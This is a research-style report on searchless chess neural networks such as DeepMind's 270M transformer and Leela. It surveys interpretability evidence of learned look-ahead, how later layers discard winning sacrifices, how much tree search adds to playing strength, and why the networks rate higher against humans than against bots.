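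A second experiment would test how much these errors affect the ratings. Before each move, a shallow search would check the network's choice and reject it if the opponent could win material within a few half-moves. The network would then play its next-best move. The original and checked versions would both play bots and humans under the same conditions. If missed tactics cause much of the gap between the network's higher rating against humans and its lower rating against bots, the check should raise the rating against bots far more. If both ratings rise by about the same amount, missed tactics do not explain the gap.

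## How far the networks calculate ahead internally

A searchless network may compute future moves within a single evaluation, even though it doesn't step through future positions. The input passes through a series of layers, each building on the output of the one before, and Ruoss and colleagues suggested that a transformer might use successive layers much as a search uses successive steps. The claim that their network loses to bots because it doesn't calculate could therefore mean that it evaluates positions only by their resemblance to familiar ones, that it looks ahead but not far enough, or that it finds the right move in an early layer and discards it in a later one.

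These possibilities predict different losses to engines. In the table, "activations" are the numbers that each layer passes to the next.

| | Refutations the network overlooks | Activations just before a blunder |
|---|---|---|
| No look-ahead | Short and long ones, wherever the position looks misleading | No information about the refutation |
| Short look-ahead | Only those beyond a certain length | At most the first moves of the refutation |
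| Discarded solutions | Mostly one kind, such as sacrifices, at any length | The full refutation, outweighed by something else |

No look-ahead and short look-ahead would also produce different rating gaps. Good human players find many short refutations, so they would often punish a network with no look-ahead. A network that overlooked only long refutations would lose points mainly against engines. If bots refute every error, the model of unpunished errors gives a gap of about 140 points when humans refute half of the errors and about 430 when they refute a tenth. Short look-ahead could therefore explain more of the 596-point gap than no look-ahead, even though it is the lesser weakness.

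### Evidence of look-ahead in a Leela network

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) gave the first evidence that a Leela network looks ahead. They studied policy play by a 15-layer transformer with 109 million parameters. The transformer keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can test how much the information stored on one square affects the chosen move.

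The team started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles and looked for ones that simple pattern recognition probably wouldn't solve. They kept a puzzle only if a tiny network of 390,000 parameters gave each of the solver's moves a probability of 10% or less and Leela gave each at least 50%. The opponent's reply also had to be easy to predict. About 22,500 puzzles remained.

In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White checkmates by moving a rook to h4. The solution is three half-moves long. If Leela chooses the knight move because it leads to checkmate, its choice should depend on information about h4, even though the knight lands on a different square.

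To test this, Jenner and colleagues made a copy of each position with one small change, such as an extra pawn, that ruined the winning move but hardly affected the tiny network's choice. They ran Leela on the original position while replacing one square's activations in one layer with those from the altered position. They measured the effect in log odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of the correct move.

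In layer 10, replacing the activations on the square where the third half-move ends lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, which turns a probability of 50% into 13%. Replacing them on the most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the square where the first move ends, lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, which turns 50% into 37%.

The team also found one way this information reaches the decision. Transformers pass information between squares through components called attention heads, and one head in layer 12 often linked the square of the third half-move to the square of the first. Cutting that link, one number among about 1.5 million, lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. Cutting the head's other 4,095 links together had a much smaller effect.

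Finally, the researchers trained a probe, a small classifier, to identify the third half-move from Leela's activations. It was 92% accurate, compared with 15% for a probe trained on a copy of Leela with random parameters. This shows that the activations contain information about the third half-move, which Leela uses, according to the interventions.

The results for these puzzles are hard to explain without some look-ahead. They don't show how often Leela looks ahead in ordinary positions, because the team chose difficult tactics that it solves. In 83% of the chosen puzzles, compared with 47% before the selection, the first two half-moves ended on the same square, usually because the solver sacrificed a piece and the opponent took it. The effects were weaker in puzzles without this pattern. Jenner and colleagues also followed only one line of play in each position, so they didn't test whether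 Leela compares several lines, as a search does.

### Longer lines and the opponent's replies

The same Leela network also shows traces of later moves. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) extended the tests to the fifth and seventh half-moves (a mate in four takes seven), using about 2,200 puzzles for the longest lines. The probes became less accurate with each further move. Their accuracy on the seventh half-move was low, though still better than on a random network, and Cruz concluded that this was close to the limit of the network's look-ahead.

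The signal's strength depended on the pattern of the moves as well as their number. It was strong when the opponent captured on the square the player had just moved to and the player then moved elsewhere, but weak when the opponent moved to a new square and the player captured there. A general search would handle both patterns equally well. Cruz found that the same attention head responded to similar patterns early and late in a line, but couldn't establish whether this was planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

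Some evidence suggests that Leela compares alternatives. In 609 puzzles, it divided its probability almost evenly between two good moves. When Cruz disturbed the activations on squares in the line starting with one of these moves, the probability of the other move often rose, even if the square belonged to the line's third half-move.

The evidence is much weaker for the opponent's replies, which matter most for avoiding a refutation. Neither study found that the square of the opponent's reply had a large direct effect when it was separate from the squares of the player's own moves, although Cruz's probes could read some information about it. Jenner and colleagues suggested that this may be because the reply is too obvious in these puzzles to need much computation, or because hiding the opponent's best reply does not make the player's move look worse.

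If the second reason is right, the experiments couldn't have detected this kind of look-ahead, because they measured how much an intervention lowered the probability of a good move, and hiding a refutation should raise the probability of a bad one. A better test would use positions in which Leela avoids a tempting blunder, and check whether disturbing the refutation's square makes it play the blunder.

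With a strict limit of seven half-moves, accuracy would also drop sharply between mates in four and mates in five. Miłosz and colleagues found a gradual decline, though they tested a newer Leela network. Such a limit would not explain why DeepMind's network lost a bishop by capturing the pawn on h3, since the refutation was complete within four half-moves.

### Winning moves that later layers discard

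Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found that the Leela network from the look-ahead studies sometimes discards a correct solution. They sent the activations from each layer straight to the part that produces the move probabilities, skipping the later layers. This showed which move the network would have played if it had stopped at that layer.

The full network solved 88.6% of DeepMind's 10,000 puzzles. Sandmann and colleagues call a puzzle "forgotten" if the full network failed it but an earlier layer had produced the whole solution. Their figures imply about 450 forgotten puzzles among roughly 1,140 failures. No layer solved the other 60%. Some of the 450 may have been lucky guesses, since every layer is another chance to pick the right move.

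To check whether luck was the explanation, the team collected 8,648 forgotten puzzles using filters like those in the original look-ahead study and repeated that study's tests. Probes identified the third half-move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. Cutting the same link in layer 12 again lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. Leela had therefore computed at least part of the solution in many of the puzzles it got wrong.

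About 87% of the puzzles in which the network discarded the solution involved a sacrifice, and in 68% of them it replaced the solution with a quiet move. Nearly half of the puzzles ended in checkmate, and about half of those were mates in two. Using terms from an old version of Stockfish's evaluation, such as king safety and threats, the researchers found that the later layers increasingly favoured safe moves over aggressive ones.

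They then tried to reverse this preference by adding a fixed set of numbers to the activations before the last layer, which made the network put less weight on reducing the opponent's threats. The changed network solved 71.7% of the 8,648 forgotten puzzles. On DeepMind's set, it solved 519 puzzles it had previously failed and failed 129 it had previously solved, which raised its accuracy to about 92%.

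The intervention is good evidence that a preference for safety causes many of these failures. But with it the network also solved 34% of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, so the intervention did more than restore forgotten moves. It made the network more aggressive in general, which helps in puzzles because many of their solutions are sacrifices. The same change might well weaken the network in ordinary games, as extra training on puzzles did in the experiment by Miłosz and colleagues.

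The last layer discards many winning sacrifices, but it also makes the network much stronger overall. In a tournament between versions of the network cut off at different layers, the full network was rated 2268 and the version without its last layer 1670. The last layer presumably helps because most tempting sacrifices don't work.

Sandmann and colleagues checked whether the training goal favoured the safer moves. Leela's policy learns to reproduce the results of a tree search, so they ran that search on the forgotten puzzles. The search spent 93% of its visits on the correct move. The network therefore seems to have learned a bias towards safer moves that suits most training positions but also affects a few positions where it is wrong.

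Leela's value estimates rarely had this fault. In 97% of the forgotten puzzles, the network's estimated chance of winning was higher after the correct move than after the move it had chosen. Choosing moves by value would therefore have avoided most of these mistakes, and DeepMind's 270M network chooses its moves this way.

### How close the missed moves came

BT4, the newer Leela transformer in the puzzle tests by Miłosz and colleagues, also often ranked the correct move highly when it chose another. The solution was its second choice in 71% of the positions it got wrong, and sixth or lower in fewer than 3%. A high rank alone doesn't show that the network calculated the solution and then rejected it. A check or a capture can rank second just because such moves are often good.

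Results from further training support the idea that many of the failures were close decisions. The researchers had BT4 play against itself without search and rewarded it for good results, while keeping its move preferences near the original ones. The two versions they analysed in detail corrected 29% of the errors in which the solution had ranked second, 11% of those in which it had ranked third, and none in which it had ranked sixth or lower. They also corrected none of the 390 errors in which the original network had given the solution a probability below 5%.

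Where the training worked, the original network had typically favoured the wrong move by only 6.5 percentage points. It had also rated these positions as nearly equal, although they contained a winning move. The researchers examined six positions individually, comparing the network's value estimates for the positions after each move. In five of the six, these estimates favoured the winning move. Playing the moves on the board gave the network information that its evaluation of the original position lacked.

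Each of the two versions corrected nearly a quarter of the wrong choices but gained fewer than 20 rating points. Near misses in puzzles evidently hurt BT4's results little against other searchless networks. They might hurt more against engines that search, which give a player fewer chances to recover from a mistake.

### Tracing a missed mate in one

BT4 missed a mate in one, queen takes h7, which shows that a network can represent the relevant facts and still choose the wrong move. Lin and colleagues approximated BT4's layers with simpler components called features, many of which represent something a chess player would recognize, such as a pawn on a particular square. They then altered individual features and recorded how the move probabilities changed.

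White's queen can safely capture on h7 because a bishop on d3 protects that square. The researchers found three features that carry this information from d3 to h7. When they cut those connections, the probability of the mating move fell from 28.8% to 23.4%. BT4 also correctly represented that Black's rook on f7 did not defend h7. When the researchers copied the feature for "defended by a rook" onto h7, the probability fell to 9.3%.

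White's own pawn on g2 unexpectedly lowered the probability of the mating move, although it has no part in the checkmate. Removing the pawn raised that probability to 91.7%, and switching off the feature that registers it raised the probability to 90.6%. Lin and colleagues explain that the pawn protects White's queen on h3, which makes the network less likely to move the queen. This can only be part of the explanation, because the probability of White's other main queen move fell to less than 1% without the pawn, and changing the feature linked to the queen's protection raised the probability of the mating move by less than four percentage points.

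The network seems to have found the solution and discarded it rather than failed to look ahead, because it represented both the attack and the absence of a defence. This fits the pattern of excessive caution, but it is a single position. Lin and colleagues describe a few other positions, including one in which BT4 looks ahead. In another, it takes into account that its mating move also stops the opponent's threat of checkmate, which is rare direct evidence that a Leela network considers what the opponent could do next.

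The team also compared the features behind BT4's two most likely moves across a larger set of positions. The 100 most influential features for each move overlapped by only 7% on average, and by less than 2% when BT4 strongly preferred one move. BT4 seems to assess candidate moves largely separately and at the same time, unlike an alpha-beta search, which uses the value of one move to decide when to stop examining another.

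### More layers in DeepMind's network

If a transformer uses its layers to look ahead, more layers might let it look further. Ruoss and colleagues trained small networks of about nine million parameters each, with different numbers of layers.

| Layers | Puzzles solved | Choice matches Stockfish's best move |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 54.7% | 51.5% |
| 4 | 40.5% | 44.3% |
| 8 | 79.5% | 60.7% |
| 16 | 81.3% | 61.6% |
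| 32 | 79.5% | 61.2% |

Both measures rose sharply between four and eight layers and stopped improving at around 16, the number of layers in the 270M network. The puzzle scores for 8, 16 and 32 layers are too close to rank, because each is based on only 1,000 puzzles and has a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points. The four-layer network did worse than the two-layer one, which no account of internal search would lead us to expect. Its training may have gone badly.

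The shallow networks' low scores would be expected if look-ahead needs several layers. But a network also needs layers for simpler work, such as working out which pieces attack which squares, so the same scores could occur without any look-ahead.

The levelling-off is just as ambiguous, because Ruoss and colleagues kept the number of parameters fixed, so the deeper networks had narrower layers. The 32-layer network may have gained room for longer calculations but lost the capacity to carry out each step well. A much larger network might still benefit from more than 16 layers. The experiment also measured accuracy, not playing strength.

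A more informative experiment would keep layer width fixed and sort the puzzles by solution length. Extra layers should help most with long solutions if they extend look-ahead, but should also help with short ones if they mainly improve the network's general judgement.

### From Leela's puzzles to the 270M network's losses

Nobody has published comparable internal tests of DeepMind's 270M network. Jenner and colleagues thought it might look ahead too, because it is similar in design and strength to the Leela network they studied. But the networks differ in ways that could matter. Leela's transformers have one input for each square, while DeepMind's network takes the position as a line of characters. Monroe and colleagues argue that its way of encoding the characters' order weakens the connection between opposite corners of the board, although a bishop can travel from one to the other. That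 criticism may not apply to the final networks, because Ruoss and colleagues say those networks learned their position encodings during training.

More importantly, the 270M network receives a candidate move along with the position. It can use all 16 layers to assess that one move, while Leela's policy has to compare every legal move in a single pass. This might let the 270M network evaluate the opponent's replies more thoroughly, but it may not have learned to do so.

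The preference for safety that makes Leela discard sacrifices does not explain the 270M network's known errors well. Two of them, a greedy pawn capture that lost a bishop and an unsound knight sacrifice, were too bold. Short look-ahead explains the errors somewhat better, especially in the game where the network favoured a rook capture and rated its own position as worse one move later. However, the researchers chose these few games as illustrations, and a network with no look-ahead could have made the same mistakes.

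The 270M network's parameters are public, so researchers could test these explanations on its losses. They would collect the blunders it makes against search engines and run the network again with each blunder as the candidate move. They would then use a probe to try to read the opponent's best reply from the activations. If the probe failed even for short refutations, the network would probably have no look-ahead in those positions. If it succeeded for short refutations but failed for long ones, the look-ahead would be too short.

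If the probe could read the whole refutation, the researchers would still need to test whether the network had used it. They could disturb the activations on the refutation's squares and measure the change in the blunder's expected value. A rise would mean that the refutation had lowered the network's estimate of the blunder, but not by enough. No change would mean that the information was present but did not affect the decision.

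## How much strength search adds, and how far later networks have come

When the same network is tested with and without search, a few hundred steps of tree search add roughly 300 to 500 rating points over value play. That gain can't by itself explain the 596-point gap between the 270M network's ratings against humans and against bots, because the network played without search in both Lichess runs. The lack of search widens the gap only if it lowers the network's rating more against bots than against people. DeepMind's results don't show whether it does, because DeepMind rated no searching program in games against people alone.

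### The same network with and without search

Ruoss and colleagues tested AlphaZero's network and a Leela network called T82 using policy play, value play and a Monte Carlo tree search with 400 simulations (walks through the tree). T82 is a convolutional network, an older design in which each layer combines information from neighbouring squares.

| Network and setting | Policy play | Value play | 400 simulations | Gain over value play |
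|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, tournament | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 | 478 |
| Leela T82, tournament | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 | 440 |
| Leela T82, Lichess against bots | 2224 | 2318 | 2620 | 302 |

Leela with search leads its own value play by 440 points, so it should score about 93% against it. Looking further ahead accounts for only part of this lead, because the tree search uses both of the network's outputs, while value play ignores the policy. In DeepMind's set-up, Leela took about 116 milliseconds per move with or without search, because value play evaluated the legal moves one after another. AlphaZero took 293 milliseconds with search and 127 in value play.

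The measured gain also depends on which other programs are in the tournament. In the first version of DeepMind's paper, whose tournament had fewer programs, AlphaZero's search added 649 points over value play instead of 478.

Search raised Leela's rating by 138 points less on Lichess than in the tournament. Chance is one possible reason, since the value-play version played only 46 games on Lichess and the searching version 44. If both scored about 50%, the standard error of the difference between their ratings would be roughly 73 points, and chance alone would produce a discrepancy of 138 points or more about 6% of the time.

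A less convincing explanation is that the searching version stopped playing before its rating had finished climbing, since Stockfish with 1.5 seconds per move reached 2940 on the same site in 42 games.

A third possibility is that search is worth more against opponents that don't search. Seven of the ten programs that Leela met in the tournament were searchless, whereas many Lichess bots run conventional engines. A searching program that wins by punishing tactical mistakes would do especially well in the tournament. Stockfish, however, had almost the same rating in both settings. That doesn't rule out this explanation, because Ruoss and colleagues ran Stockfish on different hardware in each setting, which could have hidden such an effect. With so few Lichess games, a reasonable estimate is that 400 simulations add 300 to 480 points to value play.

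### Diminishing returns from more search

A more recent experiment shows how the gain depends on the amount of search. Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, trained a small AlphaZero-style network of 6.3 million parameters from scratch in 2.5 days on one computer with eight graphics cards. Braun then had the network play Stockfish 13, an older version, limiting Stockfish to a fixed number of positions per move.

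| Simulations per move | Rating | Gain over the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| None (policy play) | 1658 | – |
| 100 | 2456 | 798 |
| 1,000 | 2925 | 469 |
| 10,000 | 3114 | 189 |
| 100,000 | 3251 | 137 |

Search raised the rating by 1,593 points without further training, and half of that gain came from the first 100 simulations. Each doubling of the number of simulations added about 140 points between 100 and 1,000 simulations, and about 40 between 10,000 and 100,000.

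Draws may account for some of this levelling-off, since they shrink rating differences between strong players. In the match that produced the highest rating, 56 of the 100 games were drawn, compared with 24 in the match that produced the policy-play rating.

The ratings are based on an earlier published estimate of Stockfish 13's strength at each limit, so they are on neither the Lichess scale nor DeepMind's. They also depend on the choice of opponent. Braun played two matches at each setting and used the one with the closer score. At 100 simulations, the other match gives 2328 instead of 2456. If the weaker opponent is used throughout, the last tenfold increase adds 179 points instead of 137, but the gains still shrink at every step.

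Search seems to help weak networks most. By interpolation between the table's rows, 400 simulations would add about 1,080 points to Braun's network over policy play. In DeepMind's tournament, the same number of simulations added 693 points to AlphaZero and 566 to Leela, which both had stronger policies. The scales differ, but we would expect this pattern if search mainly corrects mistakes, since a stronger network makes fewer of them.

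More search cannot easily make up for a weaker network, though. Braun also trained a copy with about 470,000 parameters, 13 times fewer than the original. The copy was rated 2873 with 100,000 simulations per move, while the original reached 2925 with 1,000.

### Stronger networks without search

Searchless networks have improved since DeepMind's, but by less than search adds. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) introduced the Chessformer design, which Leela's developers have since adopted. The paper's largest network, with 243 million parameters, played matches of 1,000 games against DeepMind's 270M network. With the DeepMind network's rating fixed at 2299, the Chessformer network reached 2347 in policy play and 2385 in value play, equivalent to scores of about 57% and 62%.

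The 2026 version, Leela-CF, is the Leela transformer that Monroe and colleagues also tested on puzzles. It reached 2374 in policy play and 2466 in value play on the same scale. It should therefore score about 72% against the 270M network when both use value play. In policy play, it is still the stronger of the two and needs about a fiftieth of the computation per move.

Two things changed between DeepMind's network and these later ones: the way the network represents the board, and its training data.

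DeepMind's network reads the position as a line of characters, while Chessformer has one input for each square. Each layer of a transformer uses attention to calculate how much information each input should take from the others. Favouring nearby words often helps with text, but distant squares on a chessboard can be closely connected. Monroe and Chalmers therefore let the network learn separate attention adjustments for every pair of squares.

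The 2026 version also changes these adjustments to suit the position. It compresses the whole board into a short summary and uses that to blend learned patterns of how strongly each square should attend to every other. One part of Leela-CF follows many kinds of piece movement early in the game and mostly king moves in the endgame.

Both teams compared small networks that differed only in how they represented relations between squares. In the 2024 test, the pairwise adjustments raised how often the network predicted the search's top move from 57.4% to 59.3%, whereas doubling the network's size would have added about 1.5 percentage points. In the 2026 test, the position-dependent version was 83 rating points stronger than the simplest one.

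The training data changed just as much. DeepMind's network learned to predict Stockfish's evaluations of positions from human games. The Chessformers that play for strength learned from games that an earlier Leela network played against itself, searching 600 positions before each move. Their policy output is trained to predict how the search divided its visits among the legal moves, and their value output to predict who won. The 2024 network had about 500 million such games to learn from, with about 200 positions each, compared with DeepMind's 10 million games.

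Neither team trained DeepMind's design on Leela's games, so we can't tell how much of Leela-CF's 167-point lead comes from the board representation and how much from the data. The Chessformer design is clearly not enough by itself. Maia-3 is also a Chessformer, but Monroe and colleagues trained it to predict human moves. In *CHSM8*, Badanin (2026) had various public chess models play 1,000 games each against Stockfish limited to a nominal rating of 2000. On this scale, Maia-3 was rated 2271 and DeepMind's 270M network 2505.

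Badanin's test is also a useful outside check on DeepMind's networks, though it reverses the order of the two larger ones. The 136M network was rated 2584, 79 points above the 270M network, and the 9M network was rated 2403. All three won nearly every game, so small differences in score had a large effect on the ratings. The 79-point gap comes from a difference of about 18 game points in 1,000 games. The comparison doesn't include Leela's networks because the engine that runs them kept crashing on Badanin's computers.

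The value-play results give another reason to be cautious about comparing ratings from separate tournaments, even when both fix the 270M network at 2299. T82 was 119 points above the 270M network in DeepMind's tournament, but a convolutional Leela network of 195 million parameters was 131 points below it in the 2026 tournament. T82 and the convolutional network may be different networks, or the conditions may have suited one more than the other. If T82's rating of 2418 is right, Leela-CF improved on the best searchless play of 2024 by only about 50 points.

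### Whether better networks make search less important

Leela-CF was rated 2466 in value play and AlphaZero 2470 with 400 simulations, so a recent network without search may be about as strong as an older one with it. But engines that search can use better networks too. T82 with search was rated 2858 in DeepMind's tournament, nearly 400 points above Leela-CF without search.

Monroe and colleagues replaced the 195-million-parameter convolutional network in the full Leela engine with Leela-CF. In 2,000 games at three time controls, the engine gained a little over 100 points. Without search, the same change added 278 points in policy play and 298 in value play. The better network therefore seems to supply some of what search would otherwise add, which would reduce the advantage of search by up to 200 points. Draws between strong engines also compress rating differences, so the true reduction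 is probably smaller.

Braun's results suggest a weaker effect. The small copy trailed the original by 417 points when each used 10,000 simulations and by 378 when each used 100,000. Ten times as much search reduced the difference by less than a tenth, and the margins of error are wide enough that it may not have reduced it at all. Better networks probably narrow the gap between searchless and searching play only slowly.

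### Training a network for searchless play

Leela's networks learn to imitate a search, which isn't quite the same as learning to play well without one. Miłosz and colleagues identify one problem as the way a search may spread its visits over several moves to explore, while a searchless program has to commit to one. The other problem they identify is that the training games come from a program that searches, so the games contain few of the positions that a searchless network reaches through its own mistakes.

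Their self-play training without search was meant to correct both problems. At each turn, the network chose a move at random, with moves it rated higher more likely to be chosen. Training then raised that move's probability if the network's estimate of its chances improved afterwards, and lowered it if the estimate fell. A penalty discouraged the network from abandoning moves the original network had rated highly.

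After 2,000 training steps, the best version had gained 16.6 rating points over the original's 2374, with a margin of 8.3 points. In a 1,000-game match against the original, it won 361, drew 318 and lost 321, scoring 52%. A second version, with a penalty that instead discouraged moves to which the original assigned low probability, gained 16.2 points and scored 55% in its own match.

Even 16.6 points may be too optimistic. Miłosz and colleagues trained each version only once and reported the highest result from many settings, which probably includes some luck. When they replaced the penalty with a standard reward for trying a variety of moves, too large a reward lowered the rating by as much as 576 points.

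By comparison, switching the original network from policy play to value play adds 92 points without further training. The small gain from self-play gives no sign that training by imitation alone accounts for the gap of hundreds of points between searchless and searching play. It also doesn't prove that searchless networks are near their limit, since the self-play training was short and deliberately kept the network close to where it started.

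### Imagined continuations

Some programs fall between a searchless network and a full search engine. In *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion*, Ye, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a network called DiffuSearch to predict later moves and positions as well as its next move. It uses diffusion, the method behind many image generators. The network starts with blanks and fills them in over 20 steps until they describe its next move, the resulting position, the opponent's reply and so on, for four half-moves in all. It then plays the first move. No separate program generates or checks the positions.

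The team compared DiffuSearch with transformers of the same size (about seven million parameters) trained on the same games. The ratings come from the team's own tournament, in which DeepMind's oracle had a rating of 2689.

| Program | Trained on 10,000 games | Trained on 100,000 games |
|---|---|---|
| Network that names the best move | 1075 | 1467 |
| Action-value network | 1294 | 1521 |
| Tree search with 100 simulations | 1186 | 1469 |
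| DiffuSearch | 1728 | 1995 |

DiffuSearch beat the tree search by more than 500 points with either training set. But the tree search was a weak baseline. With 100,000 games, it was only two points better than the network that outputs a move directly, whereas search added hundreds of points to Leela and AlphaZero. It evaluated positions with a network that was rated just 1078 when it chose moves using those evaluations, and a search can't correct mistakes if it misjudges the positions it reaches. The result shows that predicting a continuation helps a small network trained on little data, but not that it can replace search for a strong network.

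DiffuSearch used its training data very efficiently, though. After training on 100,000 games, it was 694 points below the oracle. DeepMind's 9M network, trained on 10 million games, was 686 points below the oracle in a separate tournament. The two tournaments had different entrants, so the similarity between the two gaps may be partly luck.

The diffusion network did better than a network trained to predict only the next move only when it predicted future positions as well as future moves. The next-move network matched Stockfish's choice in 22% of test positions. The diffusion network matched it in 15% when it predicted future moves alone, and in 41% when it also predicted the positions between them. This suggests that the network benefits from predicting future positions, and not merely from having more moves to learn.

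### Short searches

Hamara, Hamerly and colleagues (2025) combined a transformer with a short, narrow search in *Learning to Plan via Supervised Contrastive Learning and Strategic Interpolation*. They trained the network to turn positions with similar Stockfish evaluations into similar lists of numbers. They then averaged the lists separately for positions where White was winning and positions where Black was winning. The direction from one average to the other serves as a scale of advantage, and the program scores a new position by how closely its list aligns with that direction.

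To choose a move, the program scores every legal continuation, keeps the three best, and repeats the process from those three positions. Looking six half-moves ahead this way takes about 480 evaluations if each position has 30 legal moves, which is close to the 400 simulations in DeepMind's tests.

| Half-moves searched | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating of the 41-million-parameter network | 2115 | 2318 | 2433 | 2538 | 2593 |

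The gain from each additional half-move of search fell from 203 points to 55. Hamara and colleagues attribute this decline to the search being narrow and unable to return to a move once it has dropped it. Such a search would, for example, miss a good sacrifice that looks bad at first.

Tests against limited versions of Stockfish suggest that this program and the 270M network are fairly close in strength, so the program's rating of 2593 is not evidence that it is about 300 points stronger. Hamara and colleagues measured that rating against versions of Stockfish limited to particular ratings. On Badanin's scale, which also relies on a limited Stockfish, the 270M network was rated 2505. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different versions of Stockfish, set to different ratings.

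Badanin's results also include ChessLFM, a language model with 231 million parameters that learned chess from Stockfish's evaluations. It was rated 1687 when it chose each move in one evaluation, without search, and 2001 with a search three half-moves deep. The search added 314 points but raised the average time per move from 24 to 759 milliseconds.

*Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (Schultz, Adamek and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2.7-billion-parameter DeepMind language model that tracks the position and lists the legal moves with their estimated values. In one version, a separate program runs a Monte Carlo tree search and calls the model for every position. In the other, the model has learned to do the search itself by writing out a small tree as text, up to three levels deep and five moves wide, before it answers. In one example, the model's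 first choice was wrong, but writing out the tree led it to the only winning move, a capture on g6.

Both versions played more strongly as the search grew. Schultz and colleagues describe the version with a separate search program as grandmaster level when it considers between about 100 and 1,000 moves per decision. They tested it against chess engines, so calling it grandmaster level assumes that engine ratings carry over to human opponents. The model also learned to output the engine's preferred move at the end of its list, so it can finish won games without the help from Stockfish that the 270M network needed.

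### Five games against a person

None of the ratings for these later networks comes from games against strong humans, so we don't know whether Leela-CF would exceed the 270M network's 2895 on Lichess. Adding the 596-point gap to Leela-CF's rating of 2466 gives 3062, but that assumes its rating would rise by the same amount against humans as the 270M network's did. A network with fewer tactical weaknesses might gain less.

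The only game record comes from Lin and colleagues, who had Leela's transformer play five games against a person rated above 2100. The transformer used policy play and won all five. They do not report the time control or the rating system.

A 5–0 score is weak evidence of a player's rating. If the opponent was rated 2100 and there were no draws, a player rated 2299 on the same scale would win all five games about 25% of the time, and a player rated 2895 about 95% of the time. The score is therefore less than four times as likely at the higher rating. At the usual 5% level, it rules out only ratings below about 2135.

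A test against stronger opponents would need far fewer games. If the 270M network's true rating against humans is 2895 and Leela-CF's is 3062, their expected scores against opponents rated 2800 would be 63% and 82%. The difference would reach two standard errors after about 45 games each. Against opponents rated 2100, both would score at least 99%, and the same test would take about 1,400 games each. Measuring how much search adds against people is difficult for the same reason. If a network already scores 99% without search, a gain of 400 points would raise its score only to 99.9%.

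## Whether the network's style and blind spots favour some opponents

Even with perfectly calibrated ratings, the network could do better against humans than against bots. Its style may be harder for people to handle than for programs, which should show in ordinary games. Alternatively, some opponents may have deliberately exploited a weakness, which requires them to have learned something about the network.

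### An aggressive style

The chess masters who reviewed the 270M network's games for Ruoss and colleagues called its style aggressive and enterprising. It often gave up material for long-term pressure and sacrificed pieces and time to expose the enemy king, while seldom exposing its own. It also tended to choose moves that set the opponent difficult problems, even when they weren't objectively best. One reviewer enjoyed playing it more than a normal engine because they didn't feel "hopelessly crushed".

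The reviewers thought this would make the network useful for preparing openings. Professionals have analysed the best opening moves so thoroughly that they now look for slightly inferior moves that are hard to answer.

Such a style could widen the gap between the network's ratings against humans and against bots. Suppose a move loses half a pawn, but only if the opponent finds four accurate replies in a row. In blitz, that gamble is good against a person but bad against Stockfish. The reviewers' impressions aren't enough to estimate this effect in rating points. The reviewers had no comparable games by another program, and most of the network's human opponents were probably much weaker than it was, so attacks by any strong player could have looked convincing against them.

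The training did not reward moves that are difficult for humans to answer, because Stockfish's evaluations assume that both sides play well. The aggression may be a side effect of forecasting errors. The program plays the move with the highest forecast, so it tends to choose moves that the network overrates. The forecasts are probably less accurate in sharp positions than in quiet ones, so more of these overrated moves will be sharp.

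For example, suppose a sharp move is really three percentage points worse than a quiet one. If both forecasts have a standard error of two points, the sharp move gets the higher forecast about 14% of the time. If the sharp move's standard error is ten points, this rises to 38%.

If this is right, the style explanation overlaps with the missed-tactics explanation. An unsound sacrifice looks like bold play when a human fails to refute it and like a blunder when a bot refutes it, so counting its effect twice would overstate how much of the gap the two explanations cover.

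Researchers could test the reviewers' claim with Maia, which predicts human moves. For each of the network's inaccurate moves, they would use Maia to estimate how likely a human is to find the best reply, then do the same for other moves that Stockfish rates as equally bad in the same position. If people are less likely to find the best reply to the network's moves than to the alternatives, its style does make the game harder for them.

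### Leela's piece-odds networks

Leela's developers have built piece-odds networks to beat people in games that the network starts without a knight, a rook or even the queen. An ordinary engine is poorly suited to such games because it evaluates moves on the assumption that the opponent will reply well, and so rates nearly every move as losing. The piece-odds networks keep more pieces on the board and steer towards complicated positions in which a person is likely to go wrong.

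The knight-odds version has beaten grandmasters at blitz, and the queen-odds version regularly beats experienced amateurs. These results alone don't show how much the special training helps, since Leela with search is so much stronger than any human that it could probably give up some material and still win, whatever its style. A fair test would have ordinary Leela and the piece-odds version play the same people with the same piece missing, then repeat the test against engines. If the special training helps more against people than against engines, it suits human opponents in particular.

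The 270M network had no such training, so any advantage its style gives it against people is accidental. It also has no search to check whether its traps work. The piece-odds networks suggest that a style suited to human opponents could plausibly gain rating points, but they can't be used to estimate the gain for a network that never learned such a style.

### Anti-computer play

Human players learned long ago to exploit engines by blocking the centre with pawns, avoiding exchanges and preparing an attack so slowly that its result lay beyond the engine's search horizon, the furthest point it examines. Garry Kasparov beat X3D Fritz this way in 2003. With the position blocked, the program moved its pieces back and forth while Kasparov advanced on the other side of the board. Today's engines search deeper and evaluate closed positions better, so the method rarely works.

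Anti-computer chess should also be a poor method against the 270M network, because the network's typical mistake is to overlook a short tactic, and keeping the position closed avoids the positions where this is most likely to happen. A search engine needs no special strategy to exploit the weakness, because it calculates short tactics in every game. If many of the network's human opponents played anti-computer chess out of habit, they may have made it harder to beat. The missing Lichess games would show how many did.

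Closed positions might still help an opponent who wants a draw, because the network has no plan to follow when several quiet moves look equally good. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* reports that a different searchless network drew 35% of its blitz games and 41% of its even faster bullet games on Lichess, but only 5% of its games against weakened versions of Stockfish. The researchers attribute the draws to the network's inability to see repetitions, which they say Stockfish avoids.

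That is only a partial explanation, since an engine that detects repetitions should seek them when it is losing. DeepMind's network also has a rule against completing a threefold repetition in a winning position, so it probably draws less often. Still, the contrast suggests that the same blind spot can hurt a network's results far more against some opponents than others.

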